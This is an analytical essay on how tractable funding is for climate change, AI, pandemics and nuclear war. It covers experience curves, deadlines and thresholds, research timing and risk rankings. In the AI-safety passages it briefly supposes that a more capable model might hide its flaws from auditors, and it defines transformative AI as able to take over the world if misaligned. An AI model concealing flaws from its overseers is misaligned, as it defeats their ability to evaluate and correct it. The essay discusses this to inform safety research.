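How climate work compares with other causes also depends on whether the problem is existential risk or ordinary damage. If p is 0.01% and the most optimistic f for philanthropy, 15%, applies to existential risk too, then $390 billion removes 0.15 of a basis point, at a cost of $2.6 trillion per basis point. With Ord's p of 0.1%, the cost is $260 billion per basis point, compared with $125 billion for Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity programme. For ordinary damage, the same $390 billion would prevent about 3.6 million of the deaths in Bressler's projection, at roughly $110,000 each. GiveWell's best charities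 save a life for far less, $5,000, but the climate figure leaves out all the other harm that warming does.

### Measurable but crowded

People who consider climate change unusually tractable point to its measurable progress, and its track record is better than that of the other three risks. According to 80,000 Hours, projected warming on current policies fell from about 3.9°C in 2014 to 2.7°C a decade later, and would fall to 2.1°C if governments kept their pledges. Total climate finance doubled between 2019 and 2024. If that doubling had caused the whole fall, it would have avoided 1.2°C, so the earlier estimate of about 0.5°C per doubling is believable. But the projections can't separate the effect of the money from that of cheaper technology, which itself attracted money.

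A donor can't learn what a particular grant achieved by measuring emissions, either. In 2025 Founders Pledge gave $1 million to coordinate eight conservative nonprofits in defence of the Loan Programs Office, a US government lender for new energy technology. Congress kept the office but cut support for renewables in the same law. Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025) counts the office's survival as a success. A donor can add up the office's future loans but can't observe whether Congress would have kept the office without the grant.

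However, 80,000 Hours argues that the 100,000th person to work on a problem will usually achieve less than the 100th. The framework already accounts for these diminishing returns by dividing by current resources (R), so they aren't also a reason to lower f, the share of risk that a doubling would remove. An f of 10% on $15 billion of climate philanthropy gives about the same proportional progress per dollar as an f of 1.2% on the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give to AI safety.

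Crowding also means that a donor may only displace another donor. The 2023 brief suggests a 20% to 60% chance that a climate grant pays for something nobody else would have funded. This displacement is separate from f, so a donor should allow for it by counting each dollar as adding only 20 to 60 cents to the field.

Funding is also spread very unevenly around the average. In 2021 the US and Europe received about 45% of climate philanthropy, although by the guide's estimate they would produce at most 15% of future emissions. In late 2024 all the right-of-centre American groups working on climate and clean energy together received about $30 million a year, so doubling their budgets would have cost 0.2% of climate philanthropy. Such gaps can close quickly. When Breakthrough Energy, the largest funder of energy innovation policy, shut its policy programme in March 2025, Founders Pledge put $3.5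 million into a replacement within a month. A donor who funded the same idea later would have added much less.

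## What do falling clean-energy costs show about returns per doubling?

Unlike work on the other three risks, climate work has decades of price records for the technologies meant to solve the problem. Solar panels and batteries have become cheaper by a fairly steady percentage each time the world doubled the total amount it had made. Cotton-Barratt counted experience curves like these as evidence for logarithmic returns. But the percentage is not a measured value of f, because it describes the fall in price per doubling of total production, while f is the risk reduced per doubling of resources.

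### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production in the Second World War, noticed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell steadily as the factory made more of them. Wright's law is usually written as

C = C₁ · x^(−b)

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is the number of units made so far, C is the cost of the latest one and b sets how fast costs fall. Replacing x with 2x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever x was. The learning rate, or percentage fall in cost per doubling, is therefore

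learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

For a learning rate of 20%, 2^(−b) equals 0.8, so b is about 0.32. After ten doublings, the cost is 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the original.

Each doubling removes a constant fraction of the remaining cost. If the first unit costs $100, the first doubling saves $20 and the tenth saves $2.70, less than a seventh as much. So a learning rate resembles f only when f is a share of the remaining problem rather than the original one.

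### How well do the curves predict?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, closely followed by a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison.

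Their forecast for household solar power was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of five. The same trend gives about 3.5 cents for 2025, or 2.3 cents for large solar farms, which they said typically cost two thirds as much. Power from large solar farms actually cost 4.4 cents in 2025. This is almost double the forecast but well within the error they expected, and some of the gap is inflation.

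Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such errors should grow. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall. For the other 53 they made over 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of data. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error is proportional to

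τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from random shocks that accumulate, and the second from error in the estimated trend. The second is larger whenever the forecast looks further ahead than the record looks back. For solar modules, with 33 yearly changes, the trend pointed to a fall of over 80% between 2013 and 2030, but they still gave a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

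These error estimates apply to technologies already known to be improving. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago. The learning rate of a technology chosen because its costs have fallen is therefore not typical.

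For the technologies that do improve, ignoring the curve has been the worse mistake. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, from models used in climate policy, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, or 23% over the decade, and none reached 6% a year. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade. Many modellers had assumed a minimum cost or a limit on how fast anyone could build. Forecasting without those restrictions, Way and colleagues estimate a roughly 80% chance that replacing fossil fuels by around 2050 would be cheaper than keeping them. They put the expected saving at $5 trillion to $12 trillion, depending on how heavily one discounts future costs, before counting any climate damage.

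Steep curves over short periods are less trustworthy. *From Sputnik to Starship*, which fits Wright's law to rocket launches, forecasts that the cost of putting a kilogram in orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 in 2040 if the total payload launched grows by 13.3% a year. That is fewer than three doublings, so costs would have to fall by around 60% with each one. The paper also finds that progress sped up around 2010, so the trend could change again.

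### Learning rates and recent costs

When production grows by a steady percentage each year and cost falls by a steady percentage, b is the ratio of the two rates:

b = −ln(1 − yearly fall in cost) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth in production)

Way and colleagues report that solar energy grew by 44% a year over 30 years while its cost fell by about 10% a year. These figures give a b of 0.29 and a learning rate of 18%. The other rates in the table come from the same formula and are rough.

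| Technology | Yearly growth in production | Change in cost | Implied learning rate | Recent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 44% | down 10% a year | 18% | $44 per MWh (2025) |
| Onshore wind | 23% | down 4% to 10% a year | 13% to 30% | $33 per MWh (2025) |
| Batteries | 30% to 50% (assumed) | down 16% a year | 26% to 37% | $108 per kWh of storage (2025) |
| Nuclear power | growing | up two- to threefold in the US | negative | about $140 per MWh (price agreed for a British plant before 2016) |

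The estimate for wind depends a lot on the choice of data. The low end of the range uses Farmer and Lafond's series for Danish turbines, and the high end uses Way and colleagues' rounded rate for the cost of wind energy. For batteries, McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF gives average pack prices of $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025. The growth in battery production is an assumption, so the learning rate could easily be outside the range. If the cost of nuclear power doubled over five doublings of production, its learning rate would be −15%.

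The solar and wind costs come from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) report *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026). They are averages for new plants and spread the lifetime cost over all the electricity produced. Solar was no cheaper in 2025 than in 2024. The cost of hydropower rose to $62 per megawatt-hour, geothermal to $89 and concentrating solar power, which uses mirrors to make heat, to $115. IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) had recorded small rises for solar and wind, even though solar and onshore wind plants had become more than 10% cheaper to build. Financing costs, the amount of electricity each plant could produce and where developers were building had also changed. So the learning rate for the cost of a panel can differ from the rate for the cost of electricity.

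Estimates can differ even on whether costs are rising or falling. The Energyst's *Battery storage costs hit record lows as other clean power technologies Increased* reports that BloombergNEF's benchmark costs for solar and onshore wind both rose in 2025, whereas IRENA found that solar costs were flat and onshore wind costs fell.

A year or two of flat costs doesn't refute an experience curve. According to IRENA, the world added more than 500 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2025. If that raised the cumulative total by a quarter, an 18% learning rate predicts a fall in cost of about 6%. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the random part of the yearly change in module prices was typically about 15%, which could easily hide a fall of that size. But in IRENA's 2025 report, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora expect solar and wind costs to fall more slowly up to 2035 than they have so far.

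### Production, time or research?

Wright's law matters to a donor or government only if making more panels causes the cost to fall. If costs would have fallen anyway, a subsidy buys panels but doesn't make later ones cheaper. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, studied 51 products and found that forecasts based on time and on production were about equally accurate. The formula for b leads us to expect this, because when production grows at a constant rate, a curve against production is also a curve against time.

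There are other reasons for doubt. Cheaper goods attract more buyers, so low costs can cause high production. Companies that expect a large market also have more reason to pay for research, and that research may lower the cost. Some products improve before anyone sells them. Prices can also fall without any learning. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes part of the latest fall to excess factory capacity and intense competition, which can reduce profits without changing the cost of production.

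Evidence from the Second World War partly avoids these problems. The US military bought aeroplanes because it needed them, not because they had become cheap, and its orders rose steeply and then dropped. Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car similarly peaked at 400 in September 1943 and collapsed by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car kept falling.

In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) assembled three sets of wartime data and split the changes in cost into a part that moved with cumulative production and a part that continued every month regardless of production. A simple regression on the labour data gave the familiar learning rate of 20%. The rate fell to 14% when they allowed for time and used month-to-month changes.

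| Wartime data | Fall per doubling, allowing for time | Share of the total fall that goes with time |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour: 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs: over 500 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices: seven categories of purchase | 7% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and time mattered about equally. This is good evidence that buying more of something can make it cheaper, but also that a raw learning rate overstates the effect. For solar, halving b would reduce the learning rate from 18% to about 10%.

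Applying findings about bombers to solar panels is a big extrapolation, because wartime factories mostly made fixed designs, while solar manufacturers keep changing theirs. The result for contract prices also disappeared when each category had its own time trend. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research on each product, so they couldn't separate learning on the factory floor from research that grew alongside it. They also found that products varied a lot, so they advise checking a product's own history before subsidising it.

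### Why a learning rate isn't a value of f

Wright's law relates cost to doublings of cumulative production, whereas estimates of f usually consider doublings of yearly spending. At 44% annual growth, the latest year's solar production is about 30% of the cumulative total. Doubling that year's production raises the total by 30%, or about 0.4 of a doubling, and cuts the cost by 7% instead of the 18% expected from a full doubling. Normal growth would have reached the same total about nine months later. A one-year increase therefore makes solar cheaper sooner but doesn't permanently change its cost.

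A learning rate also measures a fall in unit cost rather than in risk, and unit cost affects climate risk only when it changes what people build or burn. Suppose electricity from fossil fuels costs $60 per megawatt-hour and solar has a learning rate of 20%. If a doubling cuts the cost of solar from $200 to $160, hardly anyone switches. A doubling that cuts the cost from $70 to $56 makes solar the cheapest option and could displace a great deal of coal. A cut from $30 to $24 may again achieve little, because by then the obstacles are grid connections and storage for the night. The learning rate is 20% throughout, but f is low at first, then high, then low again.

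Renewables have largely reached the third stage. According to IRENA, over 90% of the large renewable projects completed in 2025 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in their market. Dardour and colleagues report that the cost of grid batteries has fallen 95% since 2010. That fall may therefore matter more for emissions now than the next fall in the cost of solar panels.

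### From a solar subsidy to climate risk

We can use a hypothetical $10 billion subsidy to see what we would need to know to convert a learning rate into a reduction in risk. Suppose the world has already installed 2,500 GW of solar and will install another 5,000 GW over the next decade or so.

| Link | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy to deployment | $0.20 per watt; buyers would have installed half the panels anyway | 25 GW extra |
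| Deployment to cost | 18% learning rate; half of b is causal | cost 0.14% lower at first |
| Cost to more deployment | a 1% lower cost leads to 2% more installation | another 8 GW |
| Deployment to emissions | each GW avoids 0.75 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for 25 years | 620 million tonnes avoided |
| Emissions to warming | 0.45°C per trillion tonnes | 0.0003°C avoided |
| Warming to damage | the economic damage curve used earlier for climate finance | about 0.02% of expected damage |

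The third row is smaller than might be expected because the benefit fades as the installed total grows. The extra 25 GW is 1% of the total at first but only a third of 1% once the total reaches 7,500 GW, so the average reduction in cost over that period is 0.08%. Under the same assumptions, adding 25 GW when the total was only 100 GW would have led to another 23 GW by the time the total reached 2,500 GW, almost as much as the subsidy paid for.

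In this example, learning accounts for about a quarter of the benefit. The subsidy would add 25 GW if production caused none of the historical fall in cost, and 41 GW if it caused all of it. Other links could change the answer more. In a country with a fixed cap on emissions, extra solar may only free up permits for other polluters, so the fourth row could be close to zero. Cheap power could also lead people to use more. The last row measures economic damage, which can be a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe.

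IRENA estimates that renewables avoided 8.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. At the same rate, that year's operation avoided 0.004°C of warming. The estimate covers all renewables, so we can't tell from it how much any subsidy added.

### Are there similar curves for the other risks?

The cost of reading DNA is the most obvious candidate for biosecurity. It fell faster than that of any other technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, by an average of 57% a year over 13 years. Cheaper sequencing makes it cheaper to search waste water for new viruses, the first defence on Todd's list, but sequencing is only part of the cost of monitoring. If a monitoring site costs $100,000 a year and sequencing accounts for $40,000 of that, a 90% fall in the price of sequencing cuts the total by 36%. Someone still has to collect the samples, interpret the results and persuade a government to act. Cheaper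 biological tools may also help an attacker, in which case falling costs would raise the risk as well as lower it.

A more useful series would record the cost of detecting an unfamiliar virus before it had infected, say, one person in a thousand. Health agencies could estimate this every year by running exercises with harmless genetic material. Progress on respirators and ultraviolet lights is even easier to track because they are manufactured goods, and Wright's law might well apply to their prices. If a doubling of production cut the price of a respirator from $50 to $40, a fixed budget would equip 25% more people. The effect on pandemic risk would still depend on who got the respirators and whether they wore them.

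AI safety has no such product. Transistor prices fell by about 39% a year over 38 years, but cheap computing helps people build dangerous systems as well as study them. Counting safety papers would give a minor result as much weight as a major one. Researchers could instead hide flaws in AI models and record what share a team of auditors finds on a fixed budget.

AI models keep changing, which makes progress harder to measure. Farmer and Lafond had a mild version of this problem with televisions, whose quality rose while their price fell. The problem could be worse for AI, because a more capable system might hide its flaws. Researchers could partly address this by testing each year's methods on an old model, to see whether the methods had improved, and on the newest one, to see whether they were keeping up.

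For nuclear war, the cost of dismantling a warhead is measurable, but each warhead removed doesn't reduce risk by the same amount. Going from 5,000 warheads to 4,900 probably changes little, while going from 100 to none removes the danger of an immediate attack. The number of serious false alarms would be a better measure of risk, but governments keep many of them secret. Emergency food is an exception, because a factory could measure the cost of producing a day's food without sunlight and might reduce it with practice.

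We would also need to separate cause from effect in any of these series. In energy, the likely bias makes production look more effective at lowering costs than it is, but funding that rises in response to danger would make work on catastrophic risks look less effective than it is. To correct for this, we would need changes in funding that were unrelated to the danger, such as, arguably, the MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear work.

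## What happens when there is a deadline, a threshold or a single big step?

Suppose a task takes 16 units of work and is worth nothing unless people finish it within ten years. A field that does 1 unit a year will fail, because it will have done only 10 by the deadline. Doubling its effort brings the total to 20, so f is 100%. A field that does half a unit a year gets to 5, or to 10 with twice the effort, so its f is 0. A field that already does 2 units a year also has an f of 0, because it will finish in time without the extra effort.

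If returns were logarithmic, all three fields would have the same f. Assuming logarithmic returns also misleads small donors. The field that does 1 unit a year is 6 units short, so a donor who pays for 3 achieves nothing unless someone else pays for the other 3. If we divided the benefit of the doubling by its cost, we would credit that donor with almost a third of a solution.

### How uncertainty smooths the step

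Few people know how much work a hard task needs. Suppose the amount lies within some range, and is as likely to fall between one amount and its double as between any other amount and its double in that range. The table shows how much doubling each field's resources would then raise its chance of success.

| Work needed | Doubling from 5 units to 10 | Doubling from 10 units to 20 | Doubling from 20 units to 40 |
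|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 16 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 12 to 20 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 8 to 32 | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| 4 to 64 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The last row applies the log-uniform model to a range of four doublings, so each doubling adds a quarter of the total. In the second row the threshold is also uncertain, but by less than a factor of two, so a single doubling still produces the whole gain. Returns are therefore smooth only when the uncertainty is wide compared with a doubling.

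Not knowing what other people will spend has a similar effect. If the task needs 16 units and a donor thinks everyone else will complete between 6 and 26 units, with every total equally likely, one extra unit has a 5% chance of being the one that completes the task. For a threshold, the number to estimate is this chance per dollar. Multiplying it by p and by the share of the risk that the finished task would remove gives the absolute reduction in risk per dollar, so f and R aren't needed.

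### Should people do the work early or late?

The doubling also has to start in time. In the field that does 1 unit a year, four years of normal work and six at double speed add up to exactly 16 units. If the extra effort starts later, doubling isn't enough. If it starts after eight years, the field would have to quadruple its effort.

A known deadline therefore favours early work, but early work is more likely to be misdirected. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) calls this problem nearsightedness. A researcher who starts decades ahead may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do something that later tools would have made easy. Ord thought specific research done that early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work that built up the field or changed its direction could be worth ten times as much.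 He recommended more of that work over the next decade and more direct research afterwards. At the time, the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040.

Ord later added a note about a reason for early research that he had missed. It came from Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. If AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on safety by then, and with logarithmic returns an extra unit of work is worth more when the total is small. The total that matters is everything people will have done by the deadline, including work nobody has started yet. Cotton-Barratt compared research aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with research aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away:

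value of early-AI work ÷ value of later-AI work = (ratio of the chances) × (ratio of how relevant today's work would be) × (total work by the later deadline ÷ total work by the earlier one)

He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable even though early AI seemed much less likely. The estimates varied enough to reverse this answer, with the five guesses for the last ratio running from 1.4 to 30.

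This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that a field which is 1% ahead today stays 1% ahead as it grows. The value of extra work then depends on how much work each problem has already received, and not on the date of the deadline. Using a median ratio of 3 for the work already received, work aimed at later AI came out about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to be somewhere between the two models.

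### What later spending does to a doubling today

The difference between these models is large for AI safety. Suppose past research equals five years of work at the current rate, the field keeps growing by 21% a year, and each doubling of cumulative work removes 5% of the risk. Someone then doubles the field's effort for this year only.

| AI arrives in | Risk removed if later work is unaffected | Risk removed if the field stays ahead |
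|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 years | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 12 years | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| 20 years | 0.03% | 1.1% |

In the middle column, an extra year of work is worth about seven times as much if AI arrives next year as if it arrives in 12 years. If AI had a one in five chance of arriving in five years and otherwise arrived in 12, the early case would account for nearly half of the expected benefit.

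AI systems that do safety research would make later work grow much faster than 21% a year. *Which questions can’t we punt* discusses which research can wait for these systems. It treats a 90% chance of large amounts of later AI work on a topic as cutting the value of working on it today by a factor of ten. This discount applies topic by topic, but one project can easily be more than twice as good as another, so it is a reason to favour some topics rather than to rule others out.

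When there is a deadline, we should compare whole spending schedules by how likely each is to succeed in time. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a single funder who decides how much to spend on research and on influence each year, and looks for the schedule that makes a good outcome most likely. Doubling this year's budget and moving the same money to another year are different changes to that schedule.

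### Work that more people can't speed up

Some work has to be done in order. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and Ord suggested that deep research might have a similar sequence of stages. He was less sure of this than of his other points, because the business examples he knew lasted a couple of years at most.

Suppose a project would take 12 years with its current staff. Eight of those years go to steps that must happen in sequence, such as training people and waiting for trial results, and a larger team could shorten only the other four. Twice the staff would finish in ten years and four times the staff in nine, but no team could finish in under eight. With a deadline 11 years away, doubling the staff would get the project done in time, so f is 100%. If the deadline is seven years away, no budget is large enough to meet it, and f is 0.

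When the date of the deadline is uncertain, doubling the team so that it finishes in ten years instead of 12 helps only if the deadline falls within those two years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives his own odds for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, with about a one in five chance of its arriving within five years and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Since the median is 12 years away, about 30% of the probability falls between five and 12 years from now, or roughly 4% a year. Finishing two years sooner therefore raises the chance of being in time by about eight percentage points. Starting two years earlier would gain about as much, with no extra staff. For sequential work, the useful measure is the time saved per dollar, multiplied by the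 chance per year that the deadline arrives.

Ord's odds also suggest that slow work is worth more than people often assume. A book takes about five years to have much influence and has a one in five chance of being too late, so it keeps 80% of its value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

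### How close is the AI deadline?

In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord treated the arrival of transformative AI as the deadline for alignment and said he couldn't rule out that such AI would arrive within nine months. Evidence since then suggests an earlier date.

Much of it comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) wrote that its original trend was a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

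A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings above 27 hours. Models would reach it in 22 months at the new pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or in about three and a half years at the old one. Errors in the 27 hours matter less than errors in the pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the date by only about four months at the new pace. None of the reanalyses changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. However, METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether that had distorted the trend.

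A model with a long horizon on test tasks, most of them in software, can't necessarily do long pieces of real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or a delay of 18 months at the current pace. The delay would be longer if internal horizons also grow more slowly, as Naam found for OpenAI between June and October.

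AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times as fast and reports that AI doing research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Whether it will compound is very uncertain, but the possibility is a reason to put more weight on early dates than Ord did in March.

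A closer deadline can raise or lower f. Suppose faster progress cuts the ten years in the first example to five. The field that does 1 unit a year now reaches 5 units, or 10 with twice the effort. Both fall short of the threshold, so its f drops from 100% to 0. The field that does 2 units a year would have succeeded in ten years without extra effort. In five years it reaches only 10 units, but doubling its effort takes it to 20, so its f rises from 0 to 100%. In AI safety, short deadlines should favour work that is already close to being usable, such as better monitoring of current systems, over founding a new research field. Averaging the two kinds of work into one f would hide this difference.

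### One vaccine, one vote

Cotton-Barratt came up with the COVID vaccine example raised against Kwa's rule, in which doubling $1 million is useless but doubling $100 billion is not. Suppose it costs $10 to vaccinate each of five billion people, or $50 billion before any other expenses. Suppose also that $100 billion gives a 40% chance of success and $200 billion an 80% chance.

Going from $1 million to $200 billion takes 17.6 doublings. The first 15 achieve nothing, and the last adds 40 percentage points. The average gain of 4.5% per doubling doesn't show this, and looks like an ordinary value of f. It is better to judge the programme as a whole, by multiplying the harm it would prevent by its chance of success and dividing by its full cost. A small early grant then counts only if it changes whether or when the large sum arrives.

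Passing a law also depends on a threshold. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, an essay on the EA Forum, notes that winning over a legislator is worth nothing until support reaches a majority, and that further votes add nothing after that. In a chamber of 100 where a bill needs 51 votes, one more supporter matters only if the bill would otherwise get exactly 50. A campaigner who thinks every total from 41 to 60 is equally likely should give each extra vote a 5% chance of deciding the result. If support is certain to stay below 45, the chance is 0.

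When a treaty needs several countries to ratify it, the value of persuading one depends on how likely the others are to join. If three undecided countries each have an independent 50% chance of joining, and all three must join, the treaty has a 12.5% chance of adoption. Diplomacy that raises one country's chance to 75% adds about six percentage points, but once the other two have joined, the same diplomacy adds 25. For a law or a treaty, the measure is the increase in the chance of adoption per dollar, multiplied by the share of the risk that adoption would remove. That share may be well below 100% if governments don't enforce what they sign.

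In the essay's comments, a critic cited research on lobbying and campaign finance as evidence of diminishing returns. The author replied that the studies didn't compare a second dollar with a first one on the same issue. For example, lobbying may work better on issues the public ignores, but that doesn't show how returns change as spending on one such issue grows.

### Diminishing and increasing returns

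*Concave and convex altruism* (Moorhouse, 2022) offers a general way to sort these cases. On a concave curve, such as the logarithmic curve, each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, while on a convex curve it achieves more. Many projects are convex at first and concave later, which makes an S-shape. Moorhouse's example is a gold mine where the first months of digging produce little because most of the gold is far below the surface.

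If every curve is concave, a donor can give each dollar to whatever would use it best at that moment, and donors don't need to coordinate. This rule fails on convex curves. If ten donors with $1 million each choose different projects that need $10 million, none of the projects will have enough money to start. If they all choose the same project, it will be fully funded. Crowdfunding sites solve this problem by collecting pledges and returning the money if a project misses its target.

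Convexity can make gambling sensible. In the threshold example, a donor who can afford 8 of the 16 units, with no one else contributing, achieves nothing by spending the money. Betting it all on red at roulette gives nearly a 50% chance of being able to pay for the whole task. Donor lotteries work on the same principle, but no casino takes a cut. Small donors pool their money, and one winner decides where all of it goes. This helps because choosing a good grant takes as much research for a small gift as for a large one.

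Moorhouse suggests asking how much of a problem a project could solve in a reasonable best case, how much money a good attempt needs, and how likely the attempt is to work, instead of asking what effect the next dollar would have. Suppose a project needs $50 million, has a 10% chance of success, and would remove a fifth of a 1% risk if it succeeded. It removes 0.02 percentage points of risk in expectation, or two basis points, at $25 million per basis point. Moorhouse intends this method for donors who can afford several such attempts, and for projects that don't depend on each other.

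### Can a cause be too neglected?

On a convex stretch of the curve, a small budget can be a disadvantage. In *A cause can be too neglected* (2020), Saulius Šimčikas, an animal welfare researcher, points out that work on a new cause is hard to start because there is no existing knowledge to build on, everyone in the first organisation is a beginner, and supporters have to be persuaded to care about something they have never heard of. He used to think it was purely a good sign that almost nobody worked on fish bred as bait or rodents fed to pet snakes. A donor who funds suicide hotlines in a poor country has none of these problems.

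Suppose a new field has to spend $3 million before it achieves anything. Each further million then removes 0.01% of a risk. An established field removes half as much per million but has no set-up costs.

| Donor's budget | Risk removed by the new field | Risk removed by the established field |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0 | 0.005% |
| $4 million | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| $6 million | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| $10 million | 0.07% | 0.05% |

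The right choice depends on the size of the gift. A reader of the essay therefore proposed measuring neglectedness, and with it tractability, for an investment of a given size instead of for one extra dollar. This doesn't help with a completely new cause, since a gift of any size is an infinite percentage increase from zero. Šimčikas says the model breaks in that case, although its formula is true by definition. For causes that are only fairly new, he finds it easier to ask directly what he could do and what might come of it. He also thinks his argument is minor, because early work on a new cause shows other people whether the cause is promising.

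80,000 Hours gives the last point more weight. It says returns might increase at very small scales within a problem area, but is unsure because the first projects produce such valuable information. It expects increasing returns to be more common within organisations than across whole fields. A charity may need five staff before it functions well, so its fifth hire can be worth more than its second. But a field contains many organisations, and if donors fund the best first, each new one tends to add less than the last. A graph of the whole field would rise in small steps of decreasing height, roughly forming a concave curve.

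This answer works well for a large research field made up of many separate projects, but less well when one organisation is the entire field or everything depends on one treaty. It also assumes that money moves to organisations that could use more of it well. The EA Forum essay on neglectedness explains that this happens among competing firms because a firm that becomes cheaper as it grows can cut its prices, take its rivals' customers and keep expanding until the savings run out. Among charities, it happens only if donors notice which of them would improve with size. A field could therefore remain stuck below the scale at which it works well, with a low f for every small donor and a high f for anyone able to pay for the whole step.

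## How much do rankings of the risks depend on the tractability numbers?

We can rank the four risks by p × f ÷ R, the absolute risk reduction per dollar from a doubling of resources. If f is the same for all four, the ranking depends only on p and R, and we can calculate how much f would have to differ between risks to change the ranking.

### A ranking with equal tractability

The table below uses two sets of values for p. The first is Toby Ord's estimates, in *The Precipice* (2020), of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century. The second is median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100, made by "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They were among the 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The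 other participants were experts. A forum post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar lists both groups' forecasts alongside Ord's. The post has no figure for climate change, so the 0.01% is 80,000 Hours' estimate.

The table uses philanthropic spending on each risk for R and an assumed value of 1% for f throughout. A basis point is 0.01 percentage points of risk.

| Risk | R per year | p (Ord) | Cost per basis point | p (superforecasters) | Cost per basis point |
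|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $1.85 billion | 10% | $185 million | 0.38% | $4.9 billion |
| Engineered pandemics | $1 billion | 3.3% | $300 million | 0.01% | $100 billion |
| Nuclear war | $42 million | 0.1% | $420 million | 0.074% | $570 million |
| Climate change | $15 billion | 0.1% | $150 billion | 0.01% | $1.5 trillion |

AI ranks first on Ord's estimates, with pandemics and nuclear war close behind. On the superforecasters' estimates, nuclear war ranks first, and reducing risk by one basis point costs about 180 times as much for pandemics as for nuclear war. Climate change ranks last on both sets of estimates.

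### Break-even ratios

The break-even ratio is how many times more tractable the lower-ranked of two problems must be for the ranking to reverse. If both problems have the same f, it is the ratio of their costs per basis point.

| Pair | Ord | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI and pandemics | AI ahead by 1.6 | AI ahead by 21 |
| AI and nuclear war | AI ahead by 2.3 | nuclear war ahead by 8.6 |
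| Pandemics and nuclear war | pandemics ahead by 1.4 | nuclear war ahead by 180 |
| AI and climate change | AI ahead by 810 | AI ahead by 310 |
| Pandemics and climate change | pandemics ahead by 500 | pandemics ahead by 15 |
| Nuclear war and climate change | nuclear war ahead by 360 | nuclear war ahead by 2,600 |

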